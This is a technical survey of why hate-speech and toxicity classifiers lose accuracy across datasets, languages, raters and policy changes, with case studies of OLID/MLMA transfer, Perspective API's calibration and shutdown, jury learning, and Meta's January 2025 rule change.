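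Even without new labels, Ren and colleagues' results show that label shift, the change in the share of offensive tweets, could by itself produce about half of the drop. OLID's official test set has 860 tweets, 240 of them offensive, according to *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026). The classifier found 67.9% of the offensive tweets, and its macro-F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. With exactly the same two rates, a classifier would have a macro-F1 of only .61 on a test set where 88.2% of tweets are offensive. The table repeats the calculation for the other languages.

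| Test set | Offensive | Score if all flagged | Expected from class balance alone | OLID classifier | Best after training on MLMA tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID | 27.9% | .22 | – | .795 | – |
| MLMA English | 88.2% | .47 | .61 | .431 | .538 |
| MLMA French | 79.6% | .44 | .68 | .366 | .637 |
| MLMA Arabic | 72.7% | .42 | .72 | .254 | .684 |

On all three MLMA test sets, the OLID classifier does worse than a rule that flags everything. But the last column matters more for reuse, because excess error compares two rules on the same target rather than one rule on two datasets. Classifiers that Ren and colleagues trained on MLMA's own tweets scored at most .538 in English, only .107 above the old classifier. Most of the .364 therefore remained after retraining, perhaps because the test is harder or its labels are noisier. In French and Arabic, retraining gained .271 and .430. By this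 measure, changing the language hurt performance more than changing the dataset, which reverses the headline result. The comparison is rough, since F1 scores are not strictly additive and the retrained classifiers may be far from the best possible.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that class balance matters most for transfer between languages, because the gains from training on MLMA were largest where the classes were most even. That is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on annotation standards.

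Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, reviewed earlier experiments in which macro-F1 fell by 2 to more than 30 points when classifiers were tested on a different dataset. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, separated differences in definition from differences in topics and class balance. When they removed comments on Wikipedia-specific topics from a training set, the classifier got better at recognising both abusive and normal tweets, although no definition had changed.

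### Fourteen languages with similar definitions

*When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, October 2026) keeps more of these factors constant. The researchers took hate-speech datasets in 14 languages, counted only posts labelled as hate as positive, and sampled most of the datasets so that about half the posts were hateful. Most of the datasets define hate in broadly the same way, as an attack on people because of a protected identity. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on each language and tested each copy on all 14.

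Models tested on their own language had a macro-F1 between .75 and .96. Some models did about as well on another language as the model trained on it. The Urdu model scored .85 on Hindi, the same as the Hindi model, and the Indonesian model scored .79 on Persian, against .80 for the Persian model. Others did worse than random guessing, which would score about .50. The Bengali model scored .42 on German, and the Chinese model scored .38 on Arabic. Similar written definitions and class balance are not enough to ensure that a classifier transfers.

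Of the factors Bokaei and colleagues measured, language similarity had the strongest rank correlation with transfer (.46). The correlation was .35 for overlap in the years of collection and −.19 for difference in dataset size. These correlations don't isolate the effect of language, because each language has its own dataset, and often its own platform, topics and annotators. For example, English, French, Spanish and German transfer well among themselves, but their datasets all come from the same 2024 source. Bokaei and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled only partly for annotation schemes and topics.

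The researchers also read posts that the models got right or wrong. Models recognised explicit hate even when they were trained on a distant language. A model trained on Persian recognised a French post that wished death on someone and added a racial insult. A model trained on Spanish caught crude insults against Chinese feminists, but missed a remark that a consort's family had ruined an emperor's reputation, which in context was an attack on women. The pattern is similar for the five kinds of post, where the two sites agree on threats and disagree on coded attacks.

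Training on all the languages together caused negative transfer for some of them. The score for Persian fell from .80 to .64, and using equal numbers of posts from each language raised it only to .67. Training on the languages that had transferred well to each other gave .83. However, the researchers chose these groups after seeing the transfer results, so the gain partly confirms a pattern they had already found.

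### One tweet, "offensive" and "hateful"

The clearest way to isolate posterior drift is to keep the posts and change the label, and OLID's extra labels make this possible. *SOLID* (2020), which describes a larger successor to OLID, calls the tweets with a group target hate speech. In OLID's training data, 33.3% of tweets are offensive, 88.2% of those have a target, and the target is a group in 27.3% of those cases. Hateful tweets are therefore

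.333 × .882 × .273 = .080,

or 8% of the total, and three-quarters of offensive tweets are not hateful.

A classifier that identified offensive tweets without a single mistake would be wrong on 25% of tweets if tested against the "hateful" label, with a macro-F1 of .61, even though the tweets and annotators are the same. In a benchmark where both labels are called "harmful", this would count as a failure to generalise.

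Researchers have to make such choices whenever they reduce several labels to two. HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab, has the labels hateful, offensive and normal. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) merged offensive posts with normal ones. Its test set has 594 hateful, 548 offensive and 782 normal posts, so 31% are positive. Counting offensive posts as positive, as Ren and colleagues did with MLMA, would have raised that to 59%. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) avoided the question by removing posts that a majority of annotators called offensive.

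Shubeli and colleagues used a different conversion rule for Davidson, a set of tweets with labels similar to HateXplain's. They count a tweet with a majority for "offensive" as hateful if at least one annotator called it hateful, and these tweets make up 69.8% of the hateful class. In HateXplain, they count a post with one vote for each of the three labels as not hateful. A single vote for "hateful" can therefore decide the label in Davidson and have no effect in HateXplain. When a classifier moves between the two datasets, part of the drift comes from these conversion rules rather than from differences between the original annotators.

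Language models also have trouble separating offensive posts from hateful ones. In Paschalides and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of HateXplain's offensive posts as hateful. With three possible labels, its macro-F1 was .604, while a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies and trained on HateXplain reached .639.

### Changing the definition on identical posts

In the same October 2026 study, Paschalides and colleagues tested how models respond when only the written definition changes. They gave seven models the same posts twice, once with just the question and possible answers, and once with the dataset's definition and label descriptions. The models were six configurations of small "decision models", which pick one of several given answers, and CoPE, a model built to apply written policies. Testing each model on four datasets gave 28 comparisons. Since the posts,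 human labels and model are the same within each comparison, any change in the verdicts comes from the instructions.

The definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decision models' verdicts. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 8 of the 28 comparisons, declined significantly in 8, and showed no conclusive change in the other 12. One model, based on Qwen3.5-4B, changed its verdict on 21% of posts in the Dynamic dataset, correcting errors on 7% of the posts and introducing errors on 14%. With the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, almost a fifth of the verdicts changed but macro-F1 moved by less than a point, so a stable score can hide many changed decisions.

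The experiment removes covariate shift completely, but it doesn't measure posterior drift, which concerns changes in people's labels. The human labels stayed fixed, so the experiment shows only how a definition changes a model's verdicts. It also compares having a definition with having none, rather than one policy with another. When agreement falls, the model may have misapplied the definition, or the annotators may have departed from it. HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so the researchers had to use the definition from Davidson. They recommend labelling the same texts under several definitions, which would supply the data needed for the left-hand sum in the formula.

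The study's ordinary transfer tests suggest that the posts themselves matter a lot. DistilBERT, a small language model, scored between .80 and .82 on the dataset it trained on. After training on MHS, a set of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it scored .273 on HateCheck, where flagging nothing would score .24. After training on Dynamic, it scored .845 on HateCheck. MHS and HateCheck define hate in similar terms, as hostility or abuse towards people because of who they are. But MHS contains ordinary comments, while Dynamic and HateCheck both consist of texts that people wrote to test classifiers. The researchers warn that definitions alone cannot explain such drops, and they seem to explain little of the drop from MHS to HateCheck.

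### Two thousand bought labels

An operator may care more about how much effort it takes to fix a drop in performance than about what caused it. In November 2026, Shubeli and colleagues measured that effort for all six transfers among Davidson, HateXplain and HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants. They trained BERT, a small language model, on one dataset and then adapted it to another using up to 2,000 labels from the new dataset. They also tried first labeling the new dataset's posts with LLaMA-3-8B and training BERT on the labels that LLaMA assigned with at least 85% confidence.

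The measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. Guessing gives .5. The table shows averages over the six moves between datasets, with posts chosen at random for labeling.

| Training on the target | No bought labels | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .672 | – | – | – |
| BERT's own confident labels | .647 | – | – | – |
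| Bought labels only | – | .765 | .852 | .891 |
| LLaMA's labels, then bought ones | .861 | .865 | .882 | .899 |

Self-training, a common technique in which a model trains on its own confident predictions, made BERT slightly worse. This fits the impossibility results for unlabelled posts. If the source and target datasets label some kind of post differently, BERT gives those target posts the wrong label and then trains on it. After training on HatEval, BERT was not confident enough about any target post to use it for self-training. BERT did much better with 200 labelled target posts than with self-training.

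LLaMA is harder to beat because it brings knowledge from outside the source dataset. Used directly, it had an average AUC of .874. Shubeli and colleagues therefore asked how many bought labels it takes to beat the best method that uses none. BERT needed between 200 and 800, depending on the move, when it had already learned from labels that LLaMA had produced or approved. With bought labels alone, BERT beat that method within 2,000 labels on only two of the six moves, both into HatEval. The figure of 200 to 800 is for the best of several ways of choosing posts to label, but one of them, buying labels for the posts LLaMA was least sure about, achieved it on every move.

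At 200 labels, the choice of which posts to label changed the average AUC by less than .01, while adding LLaMA's labels to randomly chosen posts raised it by .100. At 2,000 labels that advantage had shrunk to .008, so LLaMA's labels save money mainly early in labeling.

LLaMA's labels may not follow the target dataset's definition of hate. Among its high-confidence labels, 7.3% were wrong for Davidson, 24.2% for HatEval and 35.2% for HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99% of these errors were false positives. The prompts probably contributed, since most of them asked about "offensive" language as well as hate, which matches the broad conversion rule for Davidson better than the narrow one for HateXplain. Acquiring labels can correct such a bias, and choosing posts on which BERT and LLaMA disagreed revealed more of it. LLaMA was wrong on 39.7% of these posts, compared with 25.5% of randomly chosen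 ones.

The result depends on which posts the new labels come from. The main tests on HatEval used posts from its released training data. On HatEval's official test set, the method still scored .080 to .106 below LLaMA after 2,000 labels. Tweets with certain hashtags or terms were labeled hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets, so labels from one were a poor guide to the other, even though both belong to the same dataset and use the same definition. A company that buys labels for last year's posts could find them a poor guide to this year's for the same reason.

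Class balance also matters. About 40% to 50% of the test posts in Shubeli and colleagues' main experiments were hateful, far more than on most live sites. When Ren and colleagues adapted their OLID classifier with 50 or 200 English MLMA tweets, it sometimes gave every tweet the majority label. With 500 tweets it reached .510 on MLMA, but its OLID score fell to an average of .435 across three runs, which ranged from .248 to .686. Mixing OLID tweets into the training limited that loss to about four points. An operator can ignore the loss if the classifier will be used only on the new site, but otherwise has to keep training on the old site's posts.

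### Ten answers instead of one verdict

People may agree more easily on whether a post contains a slur or a threat than on whether it is hate speech, so perhaps a classifier shouldn't transfer its verdict from one dataset to another. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgment into ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises people, threatens them, or merely quotes somebody else's hate. A language model answers each question without seeing the others. A decision tree, trained on the source dataset's labels, then turns the ten answers into a verdict.

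If two settings differ only in how much each answer matters, the answers should transfer even when the verdict does not. Girón and colleagues trained the checklist's tree on each of three datasets, using eight language models, and compared it on unseen datasets with the same models fine-tuned on the training dataset's verdicts. The checklist had the higher average AUC in 8 of the 24 comparisons, but in none of the eight where the training dataset was MHS. Its best result was with Mistral-24B trained on HateXplain, where it scored .901 and the fine-tuned model scored .658.

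The paper emphasises another measure, the AUC on a new dataset as a percentage of the AUC on the old one, and the checklist does better on it. But a low AUC on the old dataset makes this percentage higher. With Mistral-7B trained on MHS, the checklist went from .838 to an average of .885, and fine-tuning from .908 to .890. The checklist kept more of its score, but the fine-tuned model still ranked posts slightly better. In an extreme case, a small model called DeBERTa had an AUC of .149 on its own dataset, far worse than guessing, and averaged .288 elsewhere, which counts as retaining 194% of its performance.

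The checklist beat direct questions to the same language models more consistently, by up to .197 on HateXplain. But the checklist prompts included examples and explanations, and the tree had learned from labelled data, so the split into ten questions may not explain all of the improvement.

Girón and colleagues trained the tree on source labels to weigh the ten answers, then applied it unchanged to each target. They also did not test the method's most promising use, in which an operator fits a new tree to a few hundred target labels. Correction from a small sample requires a short feature list, and the tree uses only ten yes-or-no answers.

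Another option is to take the combination from the target's written definition, which needs no labels. Paschalides and colleagues tried this with two or three questions per dataset and a fixed rule, such as "hate if the text targets a group and is abusive". On the three datasets other than HateCheck, this improved macro-F1 significantly in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. When a rule requires every condition to hold, one wrong answer can make it miss a hateful post. On HateCheck, the share of hateful posts that one model caught fell from 76% to 17%.

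Some of the component judgments are hard to make. All six decision models scored above .92 macro-F1 at identifying the group a HateCheck text was about, but none scored above .54 at identifying the kind of abuse, such as a threat or an insult, in a text from the Dynamic dataset. So the judgments that transfer most easily may not be the ones that determine whether a text counts as hate speech.

The ten questions also don't cover who is speaking, which matters for reclaimed slurs. Girón and colleagues discuss a post that contains a racial slur and was flagged by the checklist but labelled harmless in the dataset. They call the label a clear mistake, but an annotator could have chosen it deliberately, believing that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets.

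## Perspective API: one toxicity score for many sites and many raters

Perspective API is a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A site sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for how toxic the comment is. Thousands of live comment sections have used it because they had no alternative. Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was processing 500 million requests a day. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and researchers used it to study online abuse and to test language models.

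Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It will not directly help customers move to another tool.

### How ratings became a score

Under Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect, and would probably drive others out of the conversation. The first model was trained on 100,000 comments with ten ratings each, according to *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021). Later versions were trained on millions of comments, and 3 to 10 crowd workers rated each one, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, its label was .6. So the label is a rough estimate of the posterior among Jigsaw's raters, with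 a standard error of about .15 for ten raters.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw produced the normalised scores that customers receive using a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated on that collection, label shift would make them too high on a site with few toxic comments. Where 5% of comments are toxic, a score of .90 would mean only a .32 probability that a comment is toxic.

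Hartmann and colleagues also found that the raters' instructions did not match the published definition. The definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, but the instructions let raters call a comment toxic for either reason alone. Whether a comment makes people leave also depends on the reader. In a field experiment that the paper cites, people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

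*Examining the Use of the Words “Health” and “Toxicity” in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups, who also had no consistent meaning for "toxic". One moderator from Mexico associated the word mainly with masculinity, and another knew it only as a description of romantic relationships.

### What a threshold could adjust

Jigsaw let its customers choose their own thresholds. The plugin for the forum software Discourse let each site's administrators set one threshold for warning users before they posted and another for flagging posts to moderators. A site can use its threshold to be stricter or laxer than Jigsaw's raters, as long as the site would rank comments in the same order as the raters.

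Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) tested both the scores and the order on a large scale in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They collected 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, and paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 each, with five ratings per comment. A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". The sample deliberately includes many comments with middling scores, on which people disagree most, so the results for each range of scores are more informative than those for the whole sample.

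| Perspective score | Toxic according to the raters |
|---|---|
| 0 to .1 | 2% |
| .3 to .4 | 10% |
| .5 to .6 | 19% |
| .6 to .7 | 24% |
| .8 to .9 | 37% |
| .9 to 1 | 51% |

The share rises steadily, so on average the order carried over to these raters, but the probabilities did not. An operator who took the scores literally and flagged everything above .5 would remove many comments that most of these raters accepted. Raising the threshold to about .9 would correct for that.

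Perspective ranked individual comments much less reliably, and its scores correlated with the ratings at only .39. Kumar and colleagues read the 200 comments with the largest disagreements. Of the 100 that Perspective scored too high, 82 contained profanity that the raters did not mind. Of the 100 it scored too low, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. For example, "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored .83, although all five raters found it not at all toxic. A political insult in capital letters scored .48, while the raters put it at .75 on the same scale. No threshold can flag the insult without also flagging the compliment. These 200 comments are the worst cases out of more than 100,000, so they show what kind of mistake the classifier makes but not how often.

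The same problem occurs across languages, where it may be easier to fix. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. If the bias is the same for all German comments, a higher threshold for German removes it. Changing the threshold does not help much with words the classifier has not learned. Hartmann and colleagues mention an abusive Hindi word that scored .10 and its English equivalent, which scored .97.

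### A threshold for each person

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether each rater would want to see each comment, then looked for the threshold that best predicted the answers. Accuracy was 37% with one threshold for everybody and averaged 68% with a separate threshold for each person, which the paper presents as an 86% improvement.

The baseline makes this gain look larger than it is. The researchers chose thresholds that maximised F1, which rewards finding unwanted comments more than being right overall, and the best shared thresholds flagged between 65% and 91% of the sample. Given the reported precision of 35%, a rule that flagged nothing would have been right on 57% to 64% of ratings. Personal thresholds beat that rule by between 4 and 11 points. The paper describes no separate test comments, so each threshold was probably tested on the same 20 comments used to set it, which would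 raise its measured accuracy. For 21.6% of people, the best threshold was zero, which flags everything.

Setting thresholds by demographic group helped even less. Accuracy rose from 37% to at most 44% when each age group had its own threshold, and did not rise at all with thresholds by race, political leaning or LGBTQ+ identity. People in the same group evidently disagree with each other a great deal.

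### Stricter raters and different standards

Some of this disagreement is about how strict to be. In a regression that held other traits constant, Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it not important, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. People who had seen others attacked were more tolerant, with odds 0.78 times as high.

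A site can correct for a uniform difference in strictness by changing its threshold. If LGBTQ+ raters' odds of calling a comment toxic are 1.64 times as high for every comment, they are evenly split on comments that other raters call toxic with a probability of .38. A site for LGBTQ+ users could therefore lower a calibrated threshold from .50 to .38. But the regression gives each trait a single multiplier for all comments, so it could not have detected a group that is stricter about one kind of comment and more lenient about another.

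Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for such groups in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They had 641 people answer questions about their beliefs and rate 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with ordinary swearing. The table gives the correlations between those beliefs and the ratings. A dash means they reported no significant or nearly significant association.

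| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | African American English, rated as racist | Swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −.57 | +.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −.44 | +.08 | +.17 |
| Traditionalism | −.24 | – | +.25 |

Conservative raters were more lenient about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. If a site moved its threshold to suit them on one kind of post, it would suit them less on the other.

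The reversal is uneven, since the correlations for African American English are tiny compared with those for anti-Black posts, and it rests on only five posts of each kind. In a follow-up with 571 posts and 173 raters, conservative raters were again more likely to find posts in African American English offensive or racist, and the association was clearer. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in either study in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Raters' beliefs mattered more than their race, so recruiting by race alone would not have balanced the labels for these posts.

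Sap and colleagues then compared Perspective's scores with the ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at .29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at .17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .056), and they call the analysis a pilot, so it is only weak evidence about whose standard the classifier learned.

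Hartmann and colleagues add in 2026 that Jigsaw never documented who its raters were. Outside researchers can measure that the classifier flags African American English too often, but they cannot tell whether this comes from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

### How a vote hides two groups

Suppose 80% of the available raters are outsiders to a community and 20% are members. Outsiders call a reclaimed slur toxic with a probability of .90 and members with a probability of .10. A rater picked at random calls it toxic with probability

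.8 × .90 + .2 × .10 = .74.

If five random raters vote on each such post, the probability that at least three of them call it toxic is

.74⁵ + 5 × .74⁴ × .26 + 10 × .74³ × .26² = .89.

A classifier trained on the majority labels will put the posterior at .89. That looks like near-unanimous agreement, although members reject the verdict nine times in ten. For coded attacks, which members recognise and outsiders miss, the probabilities are reversed. A random rater calls them toxic with probability .26, and the majority does so with probability .11.

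Perspective's labels kept the fraction of raters who called a post toxic, which is better than keeping only the majority label. The slur would get .74 instead of .89. But a post that every rater was somewhat inclined to call toxic would also get .74. With equal numbers of outsiders and members, the slur and the coded attack would both get .50, and a moderator would take them for borderline cases. In fact, each group is 90% sure about both posts, and the two groups disagree.

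If the classifier is used on a forum where only members judge, the target posterior for slurs is .10. The classifier's estimate is .74, and more ratings from the old pool would not bring it closer to .10.

### Choosing the jury

Someone who knows which rater gave each label can separate the raters' judgments again. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how each rater would judge a new comment and lets the operator choose whose judgments count. They trained it on Kumar and colleagues' ratings because that dataset records each rater's gender, race, politics, age and education.

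The system predicts how a rater would rate a comment by combining three lists of numbers. One represents the comment and comes from a language model trained on tweets, one represents the individual rater, and one represents the groups the rater belongs to. The group numbers help because most raters labelled only 20 comments. The operator describes who should sit in each seat of a jury of, say, twelve. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and returns the verdict of the median jury, along with the share of juries that would have decided otherwise.

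In the example of the slur, a jury of three outsiders and nine members would give an average of

.25 × .90 + .75 × .10 = .30,

and coded attacks would get .70. Both verdicts flip, and nobody has labelled a new post. Provided the target community thinks like some mixture of the source's raters, choosing the right mixture recovers its posterior.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries of raters. Non-White raters' share of the jury seats was 2.9 times their share of the original dataset, and non-binary raters' share was 31.5 times theirs. The new juries changed 14% of the verdicts. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the moderators' communities would have wanted the changed verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual jurors were off by .62 on average, while a standard classifier, which makes one prediction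 for everybody, was off by 1.05. An error of .62 is still large, because "not toxic" and "slightly toxic" are only 1 point apart.

The method cannot supply opinions that the source's raters never had. If none of them knows a forum's coded phrases, no jury will recognise them, and a new written rule may require a verdict that no group would give spontaneously. Demographic categories may also be the wrong way to pick jurors, since Kumar and colleagues gained little from group thresholds and beliefs mattered much more than race in Sap and colleagues' ratings. Operators can instead choose individual raters through the interface. A more recent way to predict individual labels is to give a language model the rater's profile, as in the experiment with sentences about age. Perspective's customers could not have tried any of this, because they received one score and no information about the raters.

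### When the vendor changes the source rule

So far the source classifier has stayed fixed while the posts or the standards changed. Perspective's classifier changed too. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time, which was sensible because slurs and coded language change. But customers could not stay on an old version, Jigsaw published no list of changes, and it said that its announcement group could not cover every update.

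Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers used a later version of Perspective API to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with abuse. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%. A site that kept the same threshold would have flagged about half as many of these texts as before, although neither the texts nor its rules had changed.

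A new threshold could not have restored all the old classifications, because the update changed the order of some scores. If it had kept the order and only rescaled the scores, every change at a fixed threshold would have gone in the same direction. The 232 exceptions used to score below the other 10,000 and now score above them.

This kind of change is easy to detect, unlike posterior drift, which can't be detected from unlabelled posts. An operator can score the same file of old comments every week, and any difference in the scores must come from the vendor. If the scores change, only a site with a fixed review budget can reset its threshold without new labels.

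The same updates made published research results hard to compare. When the researchers rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, the models' toxicity ranking changed. Anyone comparing a new model's fresh scores with an older model's published ones might have credited the new model with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's update. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore text with it, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed record for later comparisons.

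### Grading classifiers with the score they copied

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself. Most of the rest used it to measure toxicity: 50 to study online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data for language models.

Some researchers trained models on Perspective's scores and then graded those models with Perspective as well. The news site and the community forum show why this is a problem. Suppose a developer trains a new classifier on the news site's verdicts and it copies them perfectly. Its error is zero when graded against those verdicts, but it is wrong on 50.4% of posts when the forum's moderators grade it. The forum's optimal rule would disagree with the news site's verdicts on 60% of posts, so it would look like a very bad classifier if graded against them.

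The loop can also include the language model. Developers have used Perspective both to remove toxic text from a model's training data and to check how toxic the trained model is. If the filter wrongly removes text in African American English or by LGBTQ+ writers, the model learns less about how these people write, and the final check cannot reveal the loss because it makes the same mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues argue this from how the systems fit together and do not measure the size of the effect.

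Human labels provide a check that doesn't depend on Perspective's own scores, and they can reveal poor performance. In one comparison the paper cites, Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress reached an F1 of at most .33 against human judgments of political incivility, whatever the threshold. Jigsaw designed the score to measure something slightly different from incivility, so the researchers who used it for that purpose are partly responsible for the poor result.

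### What a shared score was good for

Perspective has a reasonable defence, much of which Hartmann and colleagues supply themselves. It was free, returned scores within a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. In realistic tests it did better than academic hate-speech models, though still poorly. Its wide use let researchers compare their results. They also know more about its failures than about those of its competitors because Jigsaw published its training datasets and some of its own bias tests, so the long list of complaints doesn't prove that the alternatives were better.

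The argument from comparison holds when the errors are similar on both sides. If researchers use the same version of Perspective to score two months of comments from the same newspaper, a bias against swearing affects both months, and a large rise in the average score probably reflects a real change in the comments. The argument is much weaker for two communities that swear for different reasons or write in different dialects, because the bias itself can produce the difference in scores.

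For a small site, the only realistic alternative to a free classifier was often no classifier. Even a mediocre ranking saves time when a volunteer checks the highest-scoring comments, but using a borrowed rule to remove comments automatically can be worse than having no rule, as it is on the community forum.

Finding out which is the case doesn't have to cost much. Kumar and colleagues paid crowd workers $1 for 20 ratings, so five ratings for each of 300 comments would cost $75 before fees. However, the median task took 13 minutes, which works out to less than $5 an hour for the raters. Crowd workers would also be the wrong judges for a community with its own standards. A moderator could label 300 comments in 50 minutes at ten seconds each, and the labels will remain usable when the classifier changes or shuts down.

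The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its weaknesses. Detoxify, a free program that sites can run themselves, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released and reflects the same notion of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of thirteen categories, and the model behind its "latest" label can change without the customer doing anything. Hartmann and colleagues also criticize open guard models that take a written policy, because users rarely record which version of the policy they supplied. An operator can correct this by saving the model and the policy together, which was never possible with Perspective.

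## Meta's rule change of January 2025: the same platform with new labels

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules on hateful content for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. This was the reverse of the Perspective case, in which scores changed while customers' own rules stayed the same. People posted much the same things on 8 January as on 6 January, but some of those posts now deserved a different label. The source and the target are the same platform before and after one date, which is about as close to pure posterior drift as a real case gets. But it isn't a clean experiment, because Meta changed its enforcement along with its rules, and users had months to react before the company published any figures.

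### What Meta began to allow

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or gender identity. Its change log shows the old and new wording together.

| Statement | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill or abnormal | Prohibited | Explicitly allowed |
| Women should not be soldiers, police officers or teachers | Prohibited | Explicitly allowed |
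| Gay people should not hold those jobs | Prohibited | Allowed if based on religious belief |
| One sex should stay out of certain restrooms, sports or schools | Prohibited, except for health and support groups | Explicitly allowed |
| Women are property; a transgender person is an "it" | Prohibited | Not on the list |
| "I hate" or "I don't like" a protected group | Prohibited | Not on the list |

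Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, documented the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, and gave most weight to the explicit permissions. These are also the safest evidence that the rules changed. The Independent points out that the public policy only summarises the longer, mostly secret rules that moderators follow, so a deleted line doesn't prove that the rule behind it has changed. For example, Meta moved a ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment from one list to another. It also dropped "I hate" from the examples, but the introduction still mentions removing expressions of contempt.

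A less visible change affects immigrants. The policy has two tiers of severity, and only the more severe one covers attacks based on immigration status. That tier used to include calling a group thieves or filth. The new text puts "basic criminality" and "dirtiness" in the lower tier, so calling immigrants thieves now appears to be allowed, while saying the same about a nationality is still prohibited. 404 Media reported that users could now call immigrants "trash".

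These changes alter the ranking of posts. Suppose the old classifier gives .90 both to a post that calls gay people mentally ill and to one that says the same about a religious group. Under the new rules, their posteriors might be .05 and .90, respectively. No threshold on the old score can separate them. Maity and colleagues' model can separate them with a single indicator for mental-illness insults about gender or sexual orientation, with a weight of about −5.1. A moderation team could take that feature from the change log.

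### A new label or a higher threshold

Meta said it made the changes because it had been removing too much. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), its automated systems kept looking for illegal content and severe violations, but it relied more on users' reports for less severe violations. Meta switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post.

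A higher threshold can keep a post up without any change in its label. Suppose an insult has a posterior of .80 under both the old and the new rules. A system with a threshold of .50 removes it and one with a threshold of .90 leaves it up, although four out of five reviewers would still call it a violation. By the cost formula, raising the threshold from .50 to .90 means treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss instead of equally bad. The post about gay people, with a posterior of .05 under the new rules, stays up at either threshold.

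In both cases, an outsider sees Meta leave up a post that it would once have removed. To tell the cases apart, someone has to judge the post by the current rules. Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich (2025), three US senators, wrote to Meta about antisemitic posts that had been reported and reviewed twice. Each time, Meta answered that the post did not break the rules. The senators asked Meta to confirm that its policy on antisemitism had not changed in January. The public text still prohibits Holocaust denial and claims that Jewish people control governments or banks. A higher threshold for automatic removal doesn't explain why a review would clear such a post. Either the reviews were wrong or reviewers now apply a different standard. If they apply a different standard, the labels have drifted without any change in the published rule.

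Comparing countries might have helped separate the two effects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) explains that the new hate-speech rules applied worldwide at once, while other major changes initially affected only users in the United States. If the enforcement changes were initially limited to the United States, data from other countries in early 2025 would show the effect of the new rules nearly on its own. But Meta's first figures on mistakes covered only the United States, and its reports give prevalence for each platform as a whole.

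### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

Meta estimated that it removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports the reduction as more than 75%.

Removals also fell, to 3.4 million items of hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. This matters because a platform can make fewer mistakes simply by removing less. If it makes 1,000 removals, 150 of them wrong, and then switches off half of its systems at random, it will make about 500 removals, about 75 of them wrong. That is half as many mistakes, but the error rate is still 15%.

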